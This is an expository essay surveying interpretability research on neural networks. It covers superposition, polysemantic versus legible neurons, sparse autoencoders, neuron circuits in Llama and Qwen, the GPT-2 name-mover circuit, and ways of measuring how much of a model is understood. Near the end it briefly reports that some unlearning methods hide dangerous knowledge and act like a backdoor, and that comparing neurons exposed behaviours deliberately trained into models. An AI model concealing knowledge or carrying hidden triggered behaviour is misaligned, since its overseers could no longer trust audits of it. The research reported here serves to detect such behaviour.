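The neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 fires strongly for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors also introduced superposition, using the example of a circuit in which the signal from a car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

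Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how such storage could work. They trained very small networks to pass many features through few dimensions, and the networks arranged the features in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. In the pentagon, five features share a plane, with 72 degrees between neighbours. To read off how strongly a feature is present, we take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the five readings are

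1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

A later layer that ignores anything up to 0.31 will find feature 1 and nothing else. But if features 1 and 3 occur together, the readings become

0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5

and the strongest one belongs to feature 2, which is absent. The arrangement therefore works only for features that rarely occur together.

Features interfere with each other much less in larger spaces because random directions there are nearly at right angles. In n dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√n in size, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. If 50 other features are present at strength 1, their combined interference with any one reading is about √50 × 0.016, or 0.11. A later layer can easily separate a feature at strength 1 from noise of that size.

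A neuron in such a network contributes to many features' directions, so it looks polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition requires more features than dimensions. Two neurons could represent just two features along the diagonals between them, and each neuron would then respond to both features even though each feature could have had its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result would carry over to real networks. Later, in *understanding and steering llama 3*, Goodfire's researchers still described the evidence outside toy models as relatively limited, though they thought the success of sparse autoencoders offered some support.

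The neurons of language models looked even less legible. Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay that reopened the question. Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata had also started a project at OpenAI in which one language model wrote an explanation for each neuron of another, then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activations for only 5,203 of GPT-2's about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock".

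### What sparse autoencoders lost

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way around this problem. Many of their features were easy to name, but their reconstructions of the activations were imperfect. To measure the effect of these errors, researchers run a model, replace the real activations x at one layer with the reconstruction x̂, and see how much the loss rises. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

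Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that the usual way of reporting this damage made it look small. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements become harder to get as a model gets better. He therefore asked how much computing power it would take to train a model that performed as badly as the damaged one. For the best sparse autoencoders of the time, it was usually less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of what the original model had needed. This was the damage from a single sparse autoencoder at a single layer, and tracing a circuit requires them at several. He also noted that an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

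Gao basically agreed and proposed also judging sparse autoencoders on how well people could explain their features. Nanda thought the point seemed true but warned that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well.

Finding readable features or neurons in a network also doesn't prove that the network uses them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews findings that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

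### Cammarata's new reading of old evidence

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, had long been pessimistic about detailed understanding. After many months of re-examining neurons with better tools, he concluded that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He instead blames a design that made the network's later layers overflow, and visualization methods too weak to show what those layers were doing.

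The technology journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that feature visualization tended to add whiskers and fur to its images of InceptionV1's neurons, whatever the neuron responded to, because the model had learned from a collection full of cats and dogs. Cammarata's team restricted the method to follow the activations that real images produce, and also looked for what suppressed each neuron most. By these methods, neuron 4e:55 responds to V shapes, including the pointed face of a fox, a burst of flame and the front of a car. Round things such as balls and wheels suppress it.

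The circuit with the car and the dogs has a new explanation too. After tracing the signals and ablating parts of the circuit, the team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera. Their output goes to circuits for recognising cars and to circuits for recognising dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination that was supposed to store the car, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape.

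He then retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design but the same size and training data. Almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret in the original, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In the smaller ones, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while the larger ones have separate neurons for particular cars.

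His most direct test of superposition was to shrink one of InceptionV1's layers from 480 neurons to ten and retrain the network from scratch. That layer has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass it. All ten neurons were interpretable, and each covered more than a neuron in the original layer. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two others shared the round shapes. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together, these ten should have been hard to interpret.

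This is a clever experiment because it creates the shortage that superposition is supposed to solve. But it may not be a hard test of the theory. In the toy models, features went into superposition only when they were rare enough, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. Curves at different angles also resemble one another, so a network loses little by merging them. Many of the facts in a language model are rare and don't resemble one another in this way.

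Older image networks also provide some evidence against neurons as the legible parts of a network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, a 2025 analysis of AlexNet, reports that the network's neurons gave less complete explanations and were harder for people to interpret than the directions along which its activations vary most. AlexNet dates from 2012, so this could be another result of an old design, as Cammarata's account would suggest.

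### Ninety per cent with one main job

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. A gated neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign as a separate pole with its own job. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

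He acknowledges that these numbers are imprecise, because they depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Some of its other firings seemed unrelated but turned out to predict that the next word would be "boat". His tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when they fired strongly.

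Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends its range a little at a time, with each extension building on an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

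The weakness of this idea is that a patient observer can link almost any two things by a chain of reasonable steps. Researchers can test it by watching a neuron during training, when the intermediate steps would have to appear in the right order. Cammarata has done this and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

Some researchers were enthusiastic about his essay, and others were cool towards it. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of ARC objected that the public would get an unrealistic picture of the field, which he said understands less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in good news about interpretability. *The Controversial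 AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, in The Information, describes OpenAI's talks with the company about an acquisition or a partnership.

Potts's complaint was reasonable if we consider only the essay, which Cammarata himself calls a working hypothesis. It is less persuasive now because other researchers had already measured some of what Cammarata describes, and his colleagues have since tested more of it.

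### Circuits made of neurons

Almost a year before the essay, researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce had questioned the idea that neurons are unsuitable for tracing circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, it should prefer "like" to "likes". They scored each neuron's effect on this preference, kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their average values. They then calculated

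faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

Here m is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, and "none" means every neuron is set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. The researchers also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should lower the score to 0. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures and were as small as circuits made from sparse autoencoder features.

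Earlier comparisons were biased against neurons because researchers had often used the MLP block's output, the sum of what all its neurons add to the residual stream, instead of the neurons themselves. Circuits built from the entries of that sum needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from neurons. Arora and colleagues also replaced the standard method for scoring each unit's effect, which is noisy in deep networks, with a more accurate one.

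Neurons have another advantage because they are the model's own parts. A circuit made from sparse autoencoder features needs an error term for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and nobody can interpret that term.

In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step from the city to its state, and they could change the answer by steering those neurons. These results show that neurons are a workable unit for tracing what a model does, but they leave open whether nearly every neuron has a job people can name.

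### Three tests of a neuron's description

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, came out on 10 November 2026. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The paper set out three findings that would have counted against neurons as units for interpreting the model: that they rarely play an identifiable role, that they respond to too wide a range of inputs for any short description, and that they cannot be described precisely enough to predict when they fire.

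They first tested which activations matter. At every layer and for every token, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. The model therefore relies mostly on a small share of these neurons at any moment, but the share differs for each token, so the result doesn't show that the model could do without most of its neurons. It does mean that people mainly need to explain a neuron's strongest activations, which tend to be the easiest to describe.

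Bushnaq's argument also applies to this 2.9% rise in loss. If the model's loss was 2.0, and if it improves with computing power along the curve that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, then the rise is equivalent to training the model with about a third of the computing power. This conversion is very rough, and the drop in performance is real, but it is much smaller than Bushnaq's figures for sparse autoencoders, even though Tigges and colleagues interfered with every layer at once.

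Tigges and colleagues next asked how many functions a neuron has. A neuron can do the same thing in texts that look unrelated, so they traced which earlier parts of the model drove each strong firing and which later parts used it. They then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron's main mode is for Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

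AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. In the detection test, one of several the researchers ran, another model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.

This is the least demanding test. Random texts are rarely about Colorado, so even a vague description can separate them from texts that are. A harder test would use near misses, such as texts about Utah. An accuracy of 95% can also mean less than it seems for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000.

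The simulation test is much harder. A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers put these predictions in place of the real values. They measured

share recovered = (damage with the neuron ablated − damage with the simulation) / (most damage that could be undone)

and got 73% for strong activations. To score well, a description has to give the right strength at the right token, because the rest of the network depends on both. Gao had recommended a test of this kind for the ambitious programme. However, 73% is the figure for simulating neurons in their strong range, and it doesn't tell us how well a model would run if descriptions replaced most of its neurons at the same time. Small errors in one layer could add up in the next.

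Finally, the researchers used the descriptions to write new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that makes the neurons fire and don't just summarise examples. But a description that covers only part of what a neuron responds to could also pass this test.

All of these results depend on the texts the researchers used. The blogger testingthewaters praised the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), but asked whether it would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This objection is important because people want to understand models partly to predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations. Outsiders can now check some of the claims, because in November 2026 the website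 Neuronpedia made 8.6 million neurons from nine models available to browse (Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, 2026).

### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, came to similar conclusions by studying neurons' outputs. Most earlier studies had described only what makes a neuron fire, not what it adds to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they used the Jacobian lens to find which words a neuron's output makes more likely.

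One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards "John" both for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for questions about who wrote the Gospel of John. It is polysemantic by the usual definition because it fires for unrelated topics, even though it promotes the same name for both. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention that name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

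Shone and Dunlap also examined the concern that layers represent things too differently for anyone to compare neurons across them. When they moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Another concern was that facts are spread over too many neurons to read. They did usually have to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow what the model was doing.

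In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into the models. It also suggested that most of the unlearning methods they tested hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

The new studies define a neuron with one job in different ways. Cammarata asks mainly whether the things that activate a neuron belong together. Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's firings by the circuits they take part in, and Shone and Dunlap look at its output. The John neuron fails Cammarata's criterion and passes Shone and Dunlap's. Cammarata's 90% and Shone and Dunlap's 1% therefore don't measure the same quantity. The output is probably the most useful criterion for explaining an answer, because it is the neuron's only effect on the rest of the model. For predicting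 when a behaviour will appear, the inputs matter just as much.

### Where superposition may remain

Even if neurons are mostly legible, superposition might still exist elsewhere in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, all writing to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile for the network.

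Her other reason comes from parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. The idea is to write a weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each term reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. For an input x, it contributes u(v · x). Researchers train the decomposition so that, on any given input, they can switch off most of the terms without changing what the model does. The remaining terms are the parts of the weights that the model needs for that input. Since the number of terms C can be larger than the number of neurons, researchers don't have to assume that neurons are the right units.

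If MLP blocks performed many more separate operations than they have neurons, such a decomposition should need more terms than there are neurons. Linsefors notes that a version from Goodfire called VPD found fewer active terms than neurons. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about which concepts belong together. But it counts only the operations the method found, so a decomposition that missed rare ones would also give a low number.

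Some researchers at Anthropic still start from the older view. In August 2026, two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, described neurons as polysemantic and warned that perfectly readable features would not solve the whole problem. One part of a model influences a later part through the residual stream, and the strength of the direct connection is

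w · r

where w is the first part's writing vector and r is the second part's reading vector. When far more parts than dimensions share the stream, many of these products can't be zero, even for parts that have nothing to do with each other. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic team had found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

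Even if the neurons in a diagram are readable, many of the connections between them could be meaningless. Tigges and colleagues partly avoid this problem by tracing only the connections that the model uses on particular texts. Their diagrams therefore describe what happened on those texts, but not everything the weights could do.

Another objection is to the idea that a feature is a direction, which both superposition and sparse autoencoders rely on. Under this idea, a stronger feature means a longer vector, and two features together are the sum of their vectors. John Hewitt of Columbia University found exceptions to both in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). He trained a single steering vector that made a model perform four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. He also trained two vectors that each produced their own task but produced an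 unrelated third task when added together.

Hewitt looked for these vectors on purpose, and a model may rarely produce anything like them in normal use. He answers that nobody has a good definition of a natural vector. His result is a problem for sparse autoencoders because they produce a list of directions, which would be incomplete if a direction's meaning depended on its strength. In principle it is also a problem for neurons. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, but later layers might treat a large multiple differently from a small one. The texts that made neurons fire more strongly than ever before would be a good place to look for this.

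### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues studied only one model when they measured how few neurons matter. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The same happened in every family of ordinary (dense) models, though to very different degrees.

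| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that Goodfire had chosen a favourable case. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire had left it untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Choosing the strongest neurons across the whole model, instead of a fixed number in each layer, lowered this to 12%.

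Part of the apparent tidiness of mixture-of-experts models may also come from the router. Each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, so its neurons may look specialised because their inputs are alike. When the group sorted the same tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet tried this on the model that Goodfire studied, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it is routing.

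This makes explanations longer as models grow, but it doesn't make any single neuron harder to read. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed are consistent with the 286,000 in the table, because the 200 account for one choice between two verb forms, while the 286,000 preserve nearly everything the model predicts. inneratom-ai plan to test Cammarata's 90% next by labelling neurons themselves, which would be the first outside check on that number.

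The study of Transformers may already be ahead of neuroscience in explaining single neurons. In the Allen Institute's survey of the mouse visual cortex, only a small minority of neurons behaved as the textbook model predicts. In the open language models studied so far, researchers can usually describe what makes an MLP neuron fire strongly on ordinary text, and they can often tell what it adds to the output. These descriptions are much less reliable for weak firings and largely untested on strange inputs. Researchers also have to write new descriptions for each new model, because most neurons have no close counterpart in another training run.

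## Do known parts explain behaviour?

To explain how a model arrives at an answer, researchers have to show which parts work together and what each one passes on, which even a good description of every neuron wouldn't do. They have done this well for a few narrow tasks in small models. For large models, they have partial accounts of single predictions and have hardly begun to explain the long tasks that people now give to AI agents.

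### How GPT-2 picks "Mary"

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the smallest GPT-2 continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%, presumably because it requires the right name to score higher than every other token, not just the wrong name.

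A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that the model's attention heads do roughly this. They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one head sends to one chosen destination. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated, so nothing pointed to an answer. A connection mattered if changing it made the model favour "Mary" less.

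The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy "John" forward to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition through the copy at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
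| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are switched off |

The researchers checked each group of heads separately. For example, they passed many names through the weights of each name mover, and over 95% of the time the same name came out among the five highest-scoring tokens. For an average head, the figure was below 20%. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carried two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position in the sentence, and the position signal had more effect.

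Two of the groups were surprising. Induction heads normally help predict the next token of a repeated sequence, but here they signal that a name has occurred before, so we can't always infer what a head does in a new circuit from its usual function. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

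### What the circuit leaves out

On average, the full model's logit for "Mary" is 3.56 higher than its logit for "John", which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. When the researchers set all the heads outside the circuit to their average values, the difference fell to 3.10, or about 22 to 1. The circuit therefore reproduces

3.10 / 3.56 = 87%

of the preference. However, the MLP blocks were running normally throughout. When the researchers removed every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task, and they left the question of what those blocks contribute to later work. So the 87% measures how well they had found the relevant heads, and it overstates how much of the computation they could explain.

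They also tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The two did when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, almost as large as the model's entire preference for "Mary". The full model could evidently use parts that the circuit lacked, or combine parts in ways that the researchers had missed.

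Switching off all three name movers reduced the preference by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, but they didn't test this.

The circuit did help the researchers predict a mistake. If the model works by detecting a repeated name, it should make more errors when both names repeat. The researchers tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary just before the one in which John hands something over. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

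This is a respectable mechanism-grade result by the standards of neuroscience. The circuit happens to have about as many heads as the crab's stomatogastric ganglion has neurons, and in both cases researchers tested the explanation by disabling parts. But the explanation of the crab's rhythm holds for crabs in general, while that of the circuit may not fully hold for other models. In a first look at the next larger GPT-2, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affected the answer, but some of these didn't attend to either name.

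### A small network explained from end to end

The clock-face network that Nanda studied is the best example of a Transformer that people understand almost completely. It has a single layer and does modular addition: given two numbers a and b, it returns the remainder of a + b after division by 113. It represents each number as a set of angles, and the MLP block multiplies their sines and cosines to get those of the sum. The last step gives every possible answer c a score that is close to a weighted version of

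score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each k sets how fast the angle turns as the numbers increase. If c is the right answer, every term in the sum equals 1. With k = 1 alone, an answer that was off by one would still score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. With k = 14, the same wrong answer scores only 0.71. The network uses five values of k, and a wrong answer rarely scores high on all of them.

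Nanda and his collaborators confirmed this by removing frequencies from the network. Removing any of the five clearly worsened its answers, while removing the others slightly improved them. This is a whole-system explanation, which neuroscientists haven't achieved for any animal. The comparison favours the Transformer, though, because this one has a single task with a short mathematical description. A language model also has to store many facts that rarely come up.

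### Tracing one prompt through Claude

For a large model, researchers often trace how it processes a single prompt instead of explaining how it does a task in general. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for this in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder learns to do the work of an MLP block, using a few active features to get from the block's input to its output. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer l is

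f̂(l) = W(1, l) z(1) + W(2, l) z(2) + … + W(l, l) z(l)

Here z(k) lists the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and W(k, l) determines what those features add at layer l. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

To make an attribution graph for a prompt, the researchers replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder and add error terms to correct its output. They also fix every head's attention weights at the values they had when the real model processed the prompt, so that one feature's direct influence on another is the strength of the first multiplied by the weight of the paths between them. The researchers then discard weak connections, group related features by hand and test their account by changing those features in the real model.

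One graph showed how Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and, together with features for saying a capital, led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

When Haiku had to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of the next line. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They had expected it to start the line without a plan and look for a rhyme near the end.

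The researchers gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among those successes. Even a successful graph captures only part of the computation, and people needed a few hours to understand one for a prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers also chose short prompts, so the success rate might be lower for a random sample of users' prompts.

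Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". The circuit for "Mary" does explain where heads attend, but it leaves out the MLP blocks. In July 2025 Anthropic described a way to explain attention in terms of features and add these explanations to the graphs.

The Dallas graph belongs at the mechanism grade, but it explains only one answer to one question. A neuroscientist who could explain one burst of the crab's pacemaker neuron would still want to know whether the next burst worked the same way.

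### Transformers with most of their connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid tangled circuits by training a Transformer with most of its weights forced to be exactly zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then pruned every part the model didn't need.

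The models learned from Python code, in which quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has two MLP neurons. One detects quotation marks, and the other distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. Besides the two neurons, the circuit needs only five channels of the residual stream and two channels of the attention head.

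On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those for the same tasks in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. They are better mechanisms than the one for "Mary" because they include the MLP neurons and a person can follow each connection. Neuronpedia hosts a viewer for one of the models, with a warning that the work hasn't been fully validated.

Gao and colleagues found that, for a model of a given size, sparser weights made the circuits easier to understand but the predictions worse. The trade-off was less severe in larger models, but the researchers couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model also needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, so nobody will replace a leading model with a sparse one. The method is more useful for learning what circuits can look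 like. Neuroscientists have likewise learned a lot from animals they chose for their simplicity. They could count on other animals sharing some of what they found, because evolution reuses mechanisms, but it isn't clear how much of a sparse model's design carries over to an ordinary one.

### Neuron circuits and why they weren't enough

Arora and colleagues, the Transluce team that found small neuron circuits for verb agreement, also tried Anthropic's Dallas question on Llama 3.1 8B. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They then selected 23 by hand whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful, and these fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

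The match is less striking than it seems, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly based on their descriptions. The steering experiments are better evidence. When the researchers multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a constant, five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. On 50 such questions, they could usually switch the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", by changing a single neuron.

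Still, the team concluded that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are a bigger problem. In the verb-agreement task, where the model chooses between forms such as "like" and "likes", the researchers started from the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between them to reproduce just over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. They also froze the attention weights while tracing, so these circuits have the same gap as Anthropic's graphs. An account of how a model fixes a bug in a program would have to cover thousands of tokens, each with its own circuit.

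The same four researchers automated much of the work of reading circuits in *ADAG* (2026). Their system sorts a circuit's neurons into groups, works out which inputs drive each group and what it adds to the output, and has Claude Opus 4.6 write a summary. They applied it to addition, cases of harmful medical advice and the questions about capitals, and repeated some of the analysis on the larger Qwen3 32B. This fairly directly addresses the problem of having so many neurons to read. But a reader still has to check whether the summary is true, which could take as long as reading the circuit.

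Shone and Dunlap traced how models recall facts and found that a model often reaches the same fact through several interpretable paths. A correct explanation of one path may therefore fail to predict what happens when someone blocks that path, as with the name movers in GPT-2.

The most practical circuit work of 2026 has the narrower aim of finding what retraining changes in a model. Shone and Dunlap compared retrained models with the originals and found that the retraining had reused functions the neurons already had. Some of the unlearning methods appeared to work through something like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Researchers can learn this without a full account of either model because they only have to explain the difference between the two.

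### How to measure coverage

All of these circuits explain tasks or prompts that researchers picked. Any estimate of how much of a whole model researchers understand depends heavily on what they choose to count.

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of parts that have a tested description. Coverage may already be high, since Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. But this measure doesn't include how the neurons combine. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which form around 100 billion pairs in different layers. Even if all 100,000 connections in the verb-agreement circuit were understood, they would make up about 0.0001% of those pairs. This figure surely understates how much would be understood, because the neurons in most pairs probably have no useful influence on each other.

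Counting circuits would be more informative, but nobody has a good rule for where one circuit ends and the next begins. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) first assumed this was a detail to settle later, but came to see it as the main source of confusion. The essay proposes looking for parts that training keeps or discards as a unit. The idea is interesting, but the essay calls it incomplete.

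Another approach is to replace the model's parts with whatever the explanation predicts they will do, and see how well the result performs. Researchers often report this as

share recovered = (loss with nothing − loss with explanation) / (loss with nothing − loss of model)

where "nothing" means a version with the relevant parts removed. In his reply to Bushnaq, Gao warned that this produces misleadingly large numbers, and a rough calculation shows how large. Suppose that a model has a loss of 2.0 and that its explanation, run in its place, has a loss of 3.0. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so the share recovered is

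(10.8 − 3.0) / (10.8 − 2.0) = 89%

Bushnaq's conversion into computing power gives a much lower figure. On the curve that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, a model with a loss of 3.0 takes about 0.01% as much computing power to train as a model with a loss of 2.0. The same explanation therefore covers 89% of the model or 0.01% of it, depending on the measure. The lower number is closer to what most people mean by understanding a model, because even a very small model can do the easy part of predicting text, which is knowing which words are common and which tend to follow one another.

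Both numbers are averages over ordinary text, so researchers can't infer much about rare behaviour from either. For that, they could use the method Olshausen and Field applied to the visual cortex, and multiply the share of behaviours they have sampled fairly by the share of each behaviour they can explain. The result for the graphs of Haiku would be below a quarter, even if the test prompts were representative.

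### Less than 0.01%

Hilton put coverage at the very bottom of this range in an October 2026 reply to Cammarata. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The summary includes no calculation, and he may have meant "almost nothing".

His own research suggests what he would count as understanding. ARC's researchers haven't met their own strict standard even for a network with 432 parameters, and the best models have many billions. By this standard, descriptions of neurons add little understanding unless someone can combine them to predict what the whole model does.

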